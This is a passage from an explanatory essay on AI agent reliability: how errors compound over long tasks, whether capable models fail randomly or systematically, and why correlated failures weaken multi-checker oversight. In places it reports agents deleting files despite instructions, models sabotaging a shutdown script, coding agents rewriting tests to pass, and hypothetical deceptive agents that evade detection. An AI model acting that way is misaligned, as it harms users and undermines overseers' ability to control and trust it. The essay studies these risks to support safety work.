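Zhao's way around the problem is to run the same task several times. If the hazard is constant, an agent should be as likely to succeed at four separate attempts at a one-hour task as at one attempt at an equally tricky four-hour task, since both expose it to four hours of the same risk. The task length at which an agent succeeds four times in a row half the time should then be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, whose calculation Zhao cites, found that it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4. One long task was therefore riskier than several short ones of the same total length, which is what a rising hazard would produce.

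Zhao's own estimates mostly agree, but they depend heavily on which tasks are included. In METR's older data, the result held for all five leading models when Zhao compared runs launched at different times, a precaution against runs that fail together because of a shared technical fault. In the newer data, it held for nine of the ten leading models in the main analysis, but for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing and excluded those whose length it had estimated.

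Even a solid result could mean that agents make more errors as their earlier ones pile up, or that a four-hour task is more than four times as hard as a one-hour task. METR never tests one task at several lengths, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations. Zhao suggests running agents on progressively longer portions of the same task and planting errors along the way to see their effect. Other researchers have already done something close to this with a much simpler task.

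### Errors that cause more errors

People who train robots ran into this problem before modern language models existed. In imitation learning, a system learns by copying an expert. A self-driving car, for instance, might learn from recordings of a good driver. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back from the edge. Once the car drifts a little, it is in an unfamiliar situation, so it makes a larger error and drifts further.

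Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010. Suppose the learner makes a mistake with probability ε in situations the expert would encounter, and each step spent doing badly costs at most 1. Over T steps, the learner's total cost can exceed the expert's by at most:

T²ε

If each step of a T-step task has a chance ε of introducing an error, the chance of at least one error is at most Tε. In the worst case, an error spoils all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T, so the expected number of bad steps is at most T²ε. With ε at 0.001 and T at 100, this limit is 10 bad steps, compared with an expected 0.1 if errors stayed isolated. Doubling the length of the task doubles the expected number of isolated errors but quadruples the limit.

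This is a worst-case bound, and many learners do better. Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, later showed that the extra cost can grow in proportion to T if single mistakes are recoverable and the learner practises in situations that its own mistakes lead to, with an expert labelling the right action. Language models start out by imitating text, much like the car trained only on good driving. Developers then train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own actions and is rewarded for success. How quickly a model's errors add up should therefore depend a good deal on how it was trained.

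Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models make more errors after their own mistakes. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so any error is a mistake in carrying out a known procedure. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong.

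All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having answered every turn correctly. Under the pⁿ model, that would require an error rate of about 4.5% from the first turn. Instead, accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

A model's accuracy could fall over a long task because the conversation gets longer or because it fills up with the model's mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, the largest models were still almost perfect, so length alone did them little harm. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that the most likely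 continuation of a text full of errors is another error. Larger models coped better with long histories but were no less susceptible to errors in them.

However, when the researchers had the Qwen3 models reason before answering by switching on their thinking mode, accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models toward correct answers instead of likely continuations. The researchers also noticed that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. The harness removed the reasoning from previous turns, which left less earlier text to copy.

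Some simpler remedies worked less well. Asking a model to check its earlier work before each turn helped some models at first, but the checking used up their context, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Other models made new arithmetic errors while checking. Taking a majority vote among several answers brought only small gains, although a later experiment used voting at every step to complete a million-step puzzle. Hiding all but the most recent turns worked well, but only because the task was to keep a running total, which makes older turns unnecessary. An agent that could see only its most recent work on a software project would lose information it needed.

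It is unclear how much of this carries over to real work. The researchers read other people's annotated records of failed agent runs and judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in roughly 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test. In one shopping task, an agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent may repeat a failed action because it has no better idea, and a reader can't easily distinguish that from copying its own mistakes. Thinking models have also become standard since the experiment, so the original effect is probably weaker in the agents people use today. These agents can still be misled by the content of an earlier error. If an agent wrongly notes that a folder contains only test data, it may reason correctly from that note and delete important files.

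### Errors that agents repair

In a March 2023 talk, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, used the pⁿ model to argue that autoregressive language models, the usual kind, could not be made reliable. His slide was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and treat everything already written as fixed. If each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

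The mathematics is right, but the argument leaves out repair. A model cannot unwrite a token, but it can write "that was wrong" and continue correctly. An agent can also run a test, see it fail and fix the code. Suppose an agent that is on course goes off course with probability e at each step, and an agent that is off course gets back with probability r. Over a long run, the share of time it spends off course settles at:

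e / (e + r)

With an error rate of 0.01 and a repair rate of 0.2, that share is about 5%, however long the task lasts. LeCun's conclusion is the special case in which the repair rate is zero. With the same error rate, an agent would then have a 37% chance of still being on course after 100 steps, and practically none after 1,000.

Records of real runs contain many errors that didn't stop the agent from succeeding. For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), Fan, Chen and colleagues collected 1,000 runs by five models and had people label more than 8,500 individual steps. Once an agent made a mistake, the labellers also marked later steps that depended on it as incorrect, until the agent corrected the mistake or moved on to something unrelated. The share of incorrect steps is a rough measure of how much of a run the agent spent off course. Across four sets of tasks, this share ranged from 32% to 65% in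 failed runs and from 4% to 14% in successful ones. If every error caused failure, the successful runs would have had no incorrect steps. Some of the mistakes in successful runs may not have mattered to the final result, so the figures don't prove that the agents repaired them all.

Agents also seem to be getting better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read samples of failed runs and found that a newer model adapted to its mistakes much more readily than an early GPT-4 agent, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed. But the newer agents still struggled when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, likewise reports evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without an outside check.

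LeCun's argument therefore fails as a general claim about language models, and it is hard to reconcile with models that complete a week's worth of human work. But it does apply to errors that nobody can repair, such as deleting a live database. The agent also often gets no feedback in time to correct the false belief that leads to such a deletion. For example, a command that deletes the wrong folder usually finishes without the kind of error message that a broken program would produce.

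### What goes wrong in long runs

In *Vending-Bench*, a 2025 simulation by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a language model runs a simple business for a long time. It orders stock for a vending machine, sets prices and pays a small daily fee. No single decision is difficult, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens. The better models made a profit in most runs. Every model had some runs that failed, however, because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or became fixated on something irrelevant, and it rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the business had closed and tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

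Backlund and Petersson found no clear relationship between when an agent's context filled up and when it broke down, which suggests that the agents weren't failing because they ran out of room and forgot what they were doing. A false belief about a delivery can start a breakdown while all the relevant messages are still available to the agent. Once agents are confused enough, they seem to almost stop correcting their mistakes, rather than just accumulating independent errors at a steady rate. However, the models tested are now old, and newer ones may be much less prone to these breakdowns.

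Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of length more systematically in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. Their benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens a basic task either by adding steps that the agent cannot skip or by joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs across websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The agents used versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, which newer models have overtaken.

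Under the pⁿ model, the first extensions to a task should lower the success rate the most. If each part succeeds 80% of the time, the overall success rate falls from 80% to 64%, then 51%, then 41%, and each drop is smaller than the one before. Wang and colleagues usually saw success decline slowly at first instead, then fall sharply to nearly zero. Success collapsed after very few extensions for agents on websites, and later for agents working with databases and operating systems.

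A sudden collapse suggests that the parts of a task interfere with each other, but it doesn't prove it, because the horizontal axis of the graph isn't a simple count of steps. One extension can add several actions, and joining tasks together creates extra work, such as checking that the second task hasn't undone the first. The researchers also used a language model to classify the failures, and compared its labels with a person's on only 40 runs. Their finding that faulty planning accounts for many of the failures is plausible, but the exact shares are less certain.

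Two categories of failure bear directly on safety because both involve an agent that was told about a danger and later acted as if it had not been. In the first, the instruction is still in the context but no longer affects what the agent does. One agent was told not to modify sensitive system files and later ran a script that deleted one of them. Another was told never to touch a company's payment tables and later proposed removing an index from them during a clean-up. In the second category, the instruction is no longer in the context. When one long session exceeded the context limit, the harness cut the oldest messages, including notices about who owned which files.

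A harness that compresses older messages into a summary can also lose a rule, especially one that has not yet affected the work. For example, after hours of work that does not involve the payment tables, a summary might easily leave out the rule "Never touch the payment tables." The risk grows with each compression. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping a rule, to use an invented figure, the rule would have only a 36% chance of surviving 20 rounds. The agent is also unlikely to repair the loss, because nothing in the remaining text shows that a rule is missing. The harness can fix this fairly easily by storing safety rules separately and reinserting them after every compression, although that does not help if an agent ignores a rule it can still see.

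### How far independent compounding holds

The pⁿ model gives a useful first estimate of an agent's chance of completing a task, but it is a poor forecast. It is too pessimistic when the agent gets quick feedback and can undo its mistakes, as in much of programming. It can be too optimistic when an early false belief affects every later step. The time-horizon data cannot show which effect is stronger, because differences between tasks can hide either one.

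The hazard formula has to account for repair, because an agent that notices its confusion quickly is less likely to do irreversible damage, such as permanently deleting a file. Suppose an agent never does such damage while it is on course, but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing so at each step while it is confused. With the earlier error rate of 0.01 and repair rate of 0.2, it spends about 5% of its time confused and has a 38% chance of doing damage in 10,000 steps. Doubling the repair rate lowers that chance to 22%, while a repair rate one-tenth of the original raises it to 96%.

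The average hazard rate can also mislead when some runs are more dangerous than others. If every run has a hazard of 0.0001 per step, about 63% of runs will cause damage within 10,000 steps. If one run in ten has a hazard of 0.001 and the rest have none, the average is the same, but damage is almost certain in the dangerous runs and impossible in the others, so only about 10% of runs cause damage. A developer who knew only the average would overestimate how many users are harmed and might miss the setting that puts them at risk, such as a test folder full of links to real files.

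Short tests may not predict how often an agent will fail during a week-long task. They measure its failure rate while its instructions are fresh and its notes are still accurate. Multiplying that rate by the length of the task assumes that the rate stays constant all week.

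## Do more capable AI systems fail more randomly or more systematically?

In 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that agents generally behave less coherently as they become more intelligent, an idea he called the hot mess theory. Humans, apparently the smartest animals, often change their goals and sabotage their own plans, so he doubted the assumption in many arguments about AI risk that a superintelligent system would relentlessly pursue one goal. If he is right, AI systems could keep blundering long after they become more capable than people.

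His evidence was a small survey, which Hägele and colleagues describe again in their paper. Four people drew up a list of 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous humans and institutions. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, meaning how well a single fixed goal could explain each entity's behaviour. The raters did not know the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organizations and AI models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

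The survey is weak evidence. The raters were scientists whom Sohl-Dickstein knew, and they disagreed widely about coherence, though not about intelligence. Simple things may also look coherent only because they are easy to describe. A ball rolling downhill behaves as if its goal were to minimize its potential energy, while a crow may have a good plan that an observer doesn't understand. Sohl-Dickstein raised this possibility and called the survey a pilot.

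Even if the pattern is real, a more capable but less coherent agent can be more dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction of that capability it applies coherently. An agent with ten times the capability and half the coherence would then be five times as effective.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave AI models the same task many times and split the error into two parts:

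error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a system's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose one system's estimates are always 3 units too high. Its squared bias is 9 and its variance is 0. Another system's estimates are 3 units too high half the time and 3 units too low the other half. Its average is right, so its squared bias is 0, but its variance is 9. Both systems have the same total error of 9, the sum of squared bias and variance.

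The researchers' main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

The system that is always too high scores 0, and the one that swings between too high and too low scores 1. The score describes the kind of errors a system makes, not how many, so a system that is wrong once in a million attempts can have the same score as one that is wrong half the time.

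Statisticians normally use this split to compare models trained on different data. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed, collected at least 30 attempts per question, and measured how its answers varied between attempts. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA (difficult science) and MMLU (general knowledge). They also used SWE-bench, in which agents fix real software problems, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being switched off. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3.

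For SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which unit tests (small automatic checks of the code) each attempt passed. If an agent passes a given test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p, which is the sum of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so on a single test it equals p, the pass rate. An agent that passes the test 90% of the time scores 0.9, and one that passes 10% of the time scores 0.1. The score therefore rises as an agent gets better, which is odd for a measure of incoherence. The same is true of the multiple-choice results.

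### What the experiments found

The clearest result is that, in every kind of test, variance made up more of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. For Qwen3, the rise was nearly identical at every model size, even though the larger models answered more questions correctly. In one of the most erratic cases, Sonnet 4 switched on almost every attempt between two answers about being disconnected.

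Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The shorter and longer halves of the attempts had similar accuracy, but the longer half had much higher error-incoherence. However, raising the reasoning budget, a setting that lets a model think for longer, slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. More thinking therefore doesn't by itself make a model erratic. An attempt that runs long at the same setting may be a sign that the model is struggling.

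The results for model size were mixed. On MMLU questions that needed little reasoning, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose as model size increased, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but error-incoherence did not rise on hard questions for Meta's Llama 3 models. In a revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

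They also trained small models of their own to imitate an optimizer, a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right target faster than they learned to move towards it reliably.

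When the researchers averaged E answers from o4-mini on GPQA, the variance fell in proportion to 1/E, as theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same. If a model had a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, for example, variance would make up 80% of its total error of 5. Averaging 16 answers would cut the variance to 0.25 and the total error to 1.25, so variance would make up only 20% of the error. Further averaging could not bring the error below 1, because averaging doesn't reduce bias.

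Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that averaging is harder for agents, because an agent usually can't reset the world and try again. It could draft several commands and compare them before running one, but it can't average incompatible actions, such as deleting files and leaving them alone.

The researchers took their results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI meant to run a nuclear power plant gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

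### Is this really incoherence?

A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that the measure has little to do with what people usually mean by incoherence. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million would almost never be wrong but would score as almost completely incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer would score as perfectly coherent. A reader added that the best way to play some games is to choose moves at random, so even a perfect player could look incoherent.

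The researchers conceded much of this. One replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also listed two other kinds of coherence that the paper does not measure: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within one attempt fit together. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence" where the original abstract used "incoherence". The same researcher agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence.

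But another of the researchers defended the example of the nearly perfect model. If most of its few errors are random, any wrong goal it pursues is unlikely to be the same across copies of the model or from one day to the next. This helps protect against harm that requires sustained effort, such as a takeover. It helps much less against deleted databases, because an agent doesn't have to be consistent to take one irreversible action.

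Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more technical problem with the results on model size. To calculate bias on multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues need an "average" answer, and their formula makes this almost identical to the model's most common answer. If the most common answer is correct, the bias is close to zero and nearly all of the error counts as variance, however rare the errors are. Graham and colleagues made up some answers to a question with three options and scored them with the original code:

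| Correct answers | Answers for one wrong option | Answers for the other wrong option | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine scores as more incoherent than one that guesses at random. Over a whole test, the incoherence score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer, divided by the number of wrong answers. When a larger model solves questions that a smaller one always got wrong, it has fewer wrong answers, so its score can be higher than the smaller model's even if it changes its answers less often.

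Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures to the same kind of data, including how often two attempts at a question disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of MMLU, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same was true on GPQA.

These findings are compatible with the original ones. Suppose a small model makes 50 errors on a test, 40 of them on questions it always gets wrong and 10 on questions where its answers vary. A larger model makes 10 errors, 5 of each kind. Its random errors have halved, but their share of the total has risen from 20% to 50%. Hägele and colleagues report the share, while Graham and colleagues measure how often answers change. How often an agent will do damage at random depends on the number of random errors, and on these tests larger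 models made fewer of them.

This criticism applies less to the result about length. Models made more errors on the questions that took them longest, and variance made up a larger share of those errors, so the variance itself must have risen.

The LessWrong critique also questions the toy optimizer experiment. The smaller models had a large bias because they lacked the ability to follow the path to the lowest point and got stuck, not because they tended toward a different point. The experiment is therefore little help in predicting whether a highly capable system would pursue the wrong goal.

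### Does longer reasoning cause the scatter?

Comparing long and short attempts at the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but it doesn't show that length makes the answers vary more. Another critic pointed out that a question may have only one answer that a model can justify briefly and several that it can justify at length. Answers from long attempts would then vary more because of the question's structure, whichever model answered it.

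Errors may also make reasoning longer. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that most reasoning failures begin early. The model then often continues for many more steps, each plausible in itself and consistent with the original false premise. This makes wrong attempts longer than correct ones. It can't fully explain what Hägele and colleagues found, because the longer attempts in their study were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

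An agent's attempts at a task may vary widely even when each one looks coherent. In one attempt, the agent might assume that a folder contains test data, reason carefully from that assumption, and delete the folder. In the next, it might assume that the folder contains a backup and keep it. An observer who saw only the first attempt could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent had a harmful goal.

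### Will training remove the problem?

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that we should expect coherent AI partly because companies are working hard to build systems that can solve difficult problems over long periods. The original paper argues that coherence should be hard to achieve because optimizers of a fixed goal make up a vanishingly small fraction of all possible systems of the same general type. The critic replies that this is equally true of systems that write grammatical English. Developers train systems to have the properties they want rather than picking them at random.

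One of the researchers accepted the comparison and said the point was that developers have to work for almost every useful property, including coherence. But developers are trying to reduce total error and do not much care whether the remaining errors are bias or variance. The paper is about what those remaining errors will look like.

The critic is probably right about the overall direction. To complete a task that would take a person a week, an agent must act coherently for long stretches, and the time horizons METR measures have grown quickly. But we can learn little from a long time horizon about the runs that fail. An agent could become ten times more reliable and still do something senseless in most of its remaining failures.

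The critic and the researchers also disagree about deceptive systems, which would behave well until they could safely pursue their own aims. The critic accuses the paper of more or less assuming that such systems don't exist. The researchers answer that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want. But this bias would appear only when the system acted on its aims. During a test it would try to behave well, so any errors it made would look like ordinary ones, which makes multiple-choice questions poor evidence about deception.

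One reader defended the research more modestly, arguing that a system with strong general abilities and a wrong goal should usually fail in the same direction, because it is good at achieving that goal. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence that current models are not such systems. The reader thought a well-calibrated summary would call this evidence "extremely weak", which seems fair for models this far from superintelligence.

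### What newer models do

Later studies have tested newer models, though with different measures. The leading models now rarely contradict themselves on short questions. Graham and colleagues put 175 questions, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, to 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Fable 5. They asked each model every question 20 times. Another AI model then grouped the answers, separating any that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Depending on the model, all 20 answers were compatible on 71% to 94% of the questions.

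Graham and colleagues chose clear, important questions because even a coherent agent can give different answers when a question is ambiguous or when it has no preference between the answers. They mention an experiment in which models sabotaged a script meant to shut them down. Other researchers found that most of this resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. Some of the scatter in the answers to Hägele and colleagues' safety questions may have a similar explanation. However, Graham and colleagues' questions also resemble those that developers train models to answer well, and none required a long series of actions.

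Agents vary more from run to run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, with releases up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. The tasks came from two sets, one of web research and other general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. Even with deliberate randomness switched off where a model allowed it, agents that could complete a task often did not complete it in all five runs. This consistency improved little over two years of releases, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

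That comparison between small and large models needs some care. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its consistency score is:

(2p − 1)²

An agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score of 1, just like one that always succeeds. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36, while one that succeeds 10% of the time scores 0.64. Smaller models may therefore look consistent partly because they reliably fail.

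*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested four models on 200 questions, ten times each. The questions required combining facts from several documents, which the models used tools to find and read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the most accurate and the most consistent, with an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions per question. The older Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.2. But 61% of Claude's errors were consistent, meaning they occurred on questions where it used at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 25% of Llama's. This is the opposite of what the hot mess theory would predict, although four models from different companies are too few to establish a trend.

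Taking a majority vote among three runs also raised the accuracy of Mehta's agents by only 0.1 to 2 percentage points. Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions that commit an agent to the wrong path. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which covers 11 model families, instead finds that when an agent fails a task it sometimes completes, the cause is a gradual drift away from the usual successful path. The tasks may explain the difference, since Mehta's agents needed only about five steps and had little time to drift. *Capable but Unreliable* also describes tasks that an agent fails every time because it keeps taking the wrong path, so the same model can fail in both ways.

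The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that, on a set of mathematics problems, the wrong answers of reasoning models matched one another more often than those of models that answer without reasoning. This is compatible with the finding that long attempts vary more than short ones, because training a model to reason could make its errors more alike overall while its longest attempts remain the least predictable.

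The hot mess theory therefore does not hold in general. More capable models contradict themselves less on short questions, but capable agents still get different results when they repeat the same long task. Whether most of their remaining errors are random or consistent seems to depend on the model and the task. None of the newer studies applies the original measure to the leading models of late 2026.

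### A consistent error is not always a strategy

Systematic errors can also be accidents, although Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment and variance with accidents. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high is biased but has no goals. Similarly, if an agent mistook every Windows junction for a real folder, it would delete the linked files on every run. This error would be pure bias, but each deletion would be a blunder because it would serve none of the agent's goals.

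Strategic harm can also vary from run to run. An agent that wanted to destroy evidence might do so only occasionally, to make detection harder, or might notice the opportunity in only some of its runs. Consistency and strategy are therefore separate questions:

| | Happens on nearly every run | Happens on some runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm serves the agent's goal** | The agent deletes incriminating records whenever it finds them | The agent deletes them at random intervals to avoid detection |
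| **Harm serves no goal** | The agent mistakes every linked folder for a real one | The agent sometimes forgets which database is live |

Hägele and colleagues partly recognize this, since they divide bias into two gaps. The first is between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the second is between what the training rewarded and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was small in their tests because a multiple-choice question has a clear right answer. In real work it may be large, and they worry that it could come to dominate as models get better at doing what training rewards. A coding agent that has learned to rewrite tests until they pass would then do so more and more reliably.

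Some apparent bias comes from grading errors. Mehta examined hard questions where agents' answers were consistently marked wrong and found that about 30% of the answers were right. The automatic grader had rejected them for small differences, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

AI models can also behave harmfully without having a stable goal. Researchers who study misalignment often train a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour and use it as a stand-in for a dangerous AI. Graham and colleagues found that many of these models contradict themselves badly. One model, trained to write insecure code, described five incompatible identities when they asked it 20 times who it was. Another, trained on details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. The insecure-code model had also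 become worse at mathematics, so the training may have damaged it more generally. Counting harmful answers would not have revealed whether these models had a consistent aim.

Repeating a task can't show whether an agent caused harm strategically, but telling the agent the fact it missed might. Repetition also can't show whether the agent forgot a warning, never looked for danger, or gave the danger too little weight, because any of these could happen on every run or only on some.

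Repeating a task can show which safeguards are likely to work. When errors vary between runs, disagreement is a useful warning. Mehta accepted an answer only if three runs agreed, which raised accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for three of the four models but left roughly 40% of the questions unanswered. If an agent makes the same error every time, its runs will agree, and this check would let the error through. Catching that error requires a check outside the model, such as a program that tests whether a folder is really a link before anything deletes its contents. Other copies of the model are also likely to make the same error in the same situation.

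## When do many AI systems make the same mistake at once?

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent for different customers, and each copy has a 1% chance per year of deleting its customer's data. On average, 10 customers lose their data each year. If the copies fail independently, the number will almost always be between 2 and 20. But if every failure has the same cause, such as a wrong assumption that all the copies make about linked folders, all 1,000 customers will lose their data in an average of one year out of 100, and nobody will lose any in the other years.

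| 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of failure | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 99.996% | 1% |
| Chance of more than 50 failures | Practically zero | 1% |
| Average of the squared number of failures | 110 | 10,000 |

Whether the shared cause is worse depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If each lost database costs $10,000, the expected loss is $100,000 a year in both cases. But harm often grows faster than the number of failures. If the company's engineers can restore 50 databases a day, they can fix 10 failures in a few hours, but 1,000 failures would take them 20 days, and some customers may go out of business while they wait. If harm grew with the square of the number of failures, a shared cause would make the average harm about 90 times greater. But if a single failure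 is enough to cause the worst outcome, a shared cause would reduce the risk, because independent agents will almost certainly produce at least one failure.

Even a weak correlation matters in a large group. If the failures of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total number of failures among n agents is:

n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1) ρ]

A correlation of only 0.1 between the 1,000 agents' failures raises the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, from about 3 failures to about 32. A bank or hospital can't detect this wider spread by testing agents one at a time. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) raises the possibility that each agent looks acceptable alone while the fleet exceeds what the institution can tolerate.

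### Why three checkers can be little better than one

Correlation also weakens a common safeguard, having several models check an agent's work. If three checkers each independently miss 10% of errors, all three miss the same error only 0.1% of the time. Reliability engineers learned long ago not to rely on multiplying failure rates this way. They usually correct for shared causes with the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from causes that disable the whole group at once. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default way to model common causes in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems.

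If m checkers each miss an error with probability p, the chance that they all miss it is:

βp + (1 − βp) × [(p − βp) / (1 − βp)]ᵐ

The first term is the chance of a shared cause. The second is the chance that there is no shared cause but every checker independently misses the error.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | All 3 checkers miss | All 10 checkers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
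| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

If half of the misses have a common cause, three checkers let through fifty times as many errors as multiplying their miss rates would predict, and adding seven more checkers makes almost no difference.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied the beta factor to AI agents. Three models each read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals from images of web pages, ten times per chemical, and their answers were combined by majority vote. The best model, GPT-5-mini, made no errors in 90 runs, while the majority vote made one. Nine chemicals are too few to show which is more reliable, but the analysis also identifies two weaknesses that extra models can't fix. If the software that counts the votes fails 5% of the time, the whole system fails at least that often.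 And if an earlier agent fetches the wrong page, all three models will read it.

### Where shared errors come from

Copies of one model are the most obvious source of correlated failure, because they have learned the same things, including the same errors. Using different models helps only partly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors in small models' rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from two different models.

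AI systems likely make the same mistakes partly because developers train them on much of the same text. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents with overlapping training data may settle on similar strategies even if the firms using them never coordinate. It also points out that many critical functions depend on a few cloud and model providers, so one provider's failure can affect them all. Shared tools have a similar effect. In April 2026, Railway's API would immediately delete a volume for any agent that requested it, whichever company had made the agent.

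Updates can make agents fail on the same day. If a new version of a harness starts to drop safety rules when it compresses long conversations, every customer who installs it gets the same fault. Agents can also pass errors on to one another, for example when several rely on a false note that one of them wrote in a shared file. In markets, they can pass errors on through prices. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated trading by language-model agents and found that their shared behaviour left a risk that diversification could not remove. Each agent's trades also changed the conditions the others faced next, so errors could compound.

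### How alike are the errors of different models?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, found that models often choose the same wrong answer. It used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the other with 71 models and about 14,000. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong. On the first leaderboard, the two models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. On the second, where each question had three wrong options, they did so 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among those options at random.

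Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

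Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A similarity score of 0 means that two models agree only as often as chance predicts, and a score of 1 means that they always agree. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

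They also tested what happens when one model grades another without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, so a judge is most lenient toward the errors it would make itself. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

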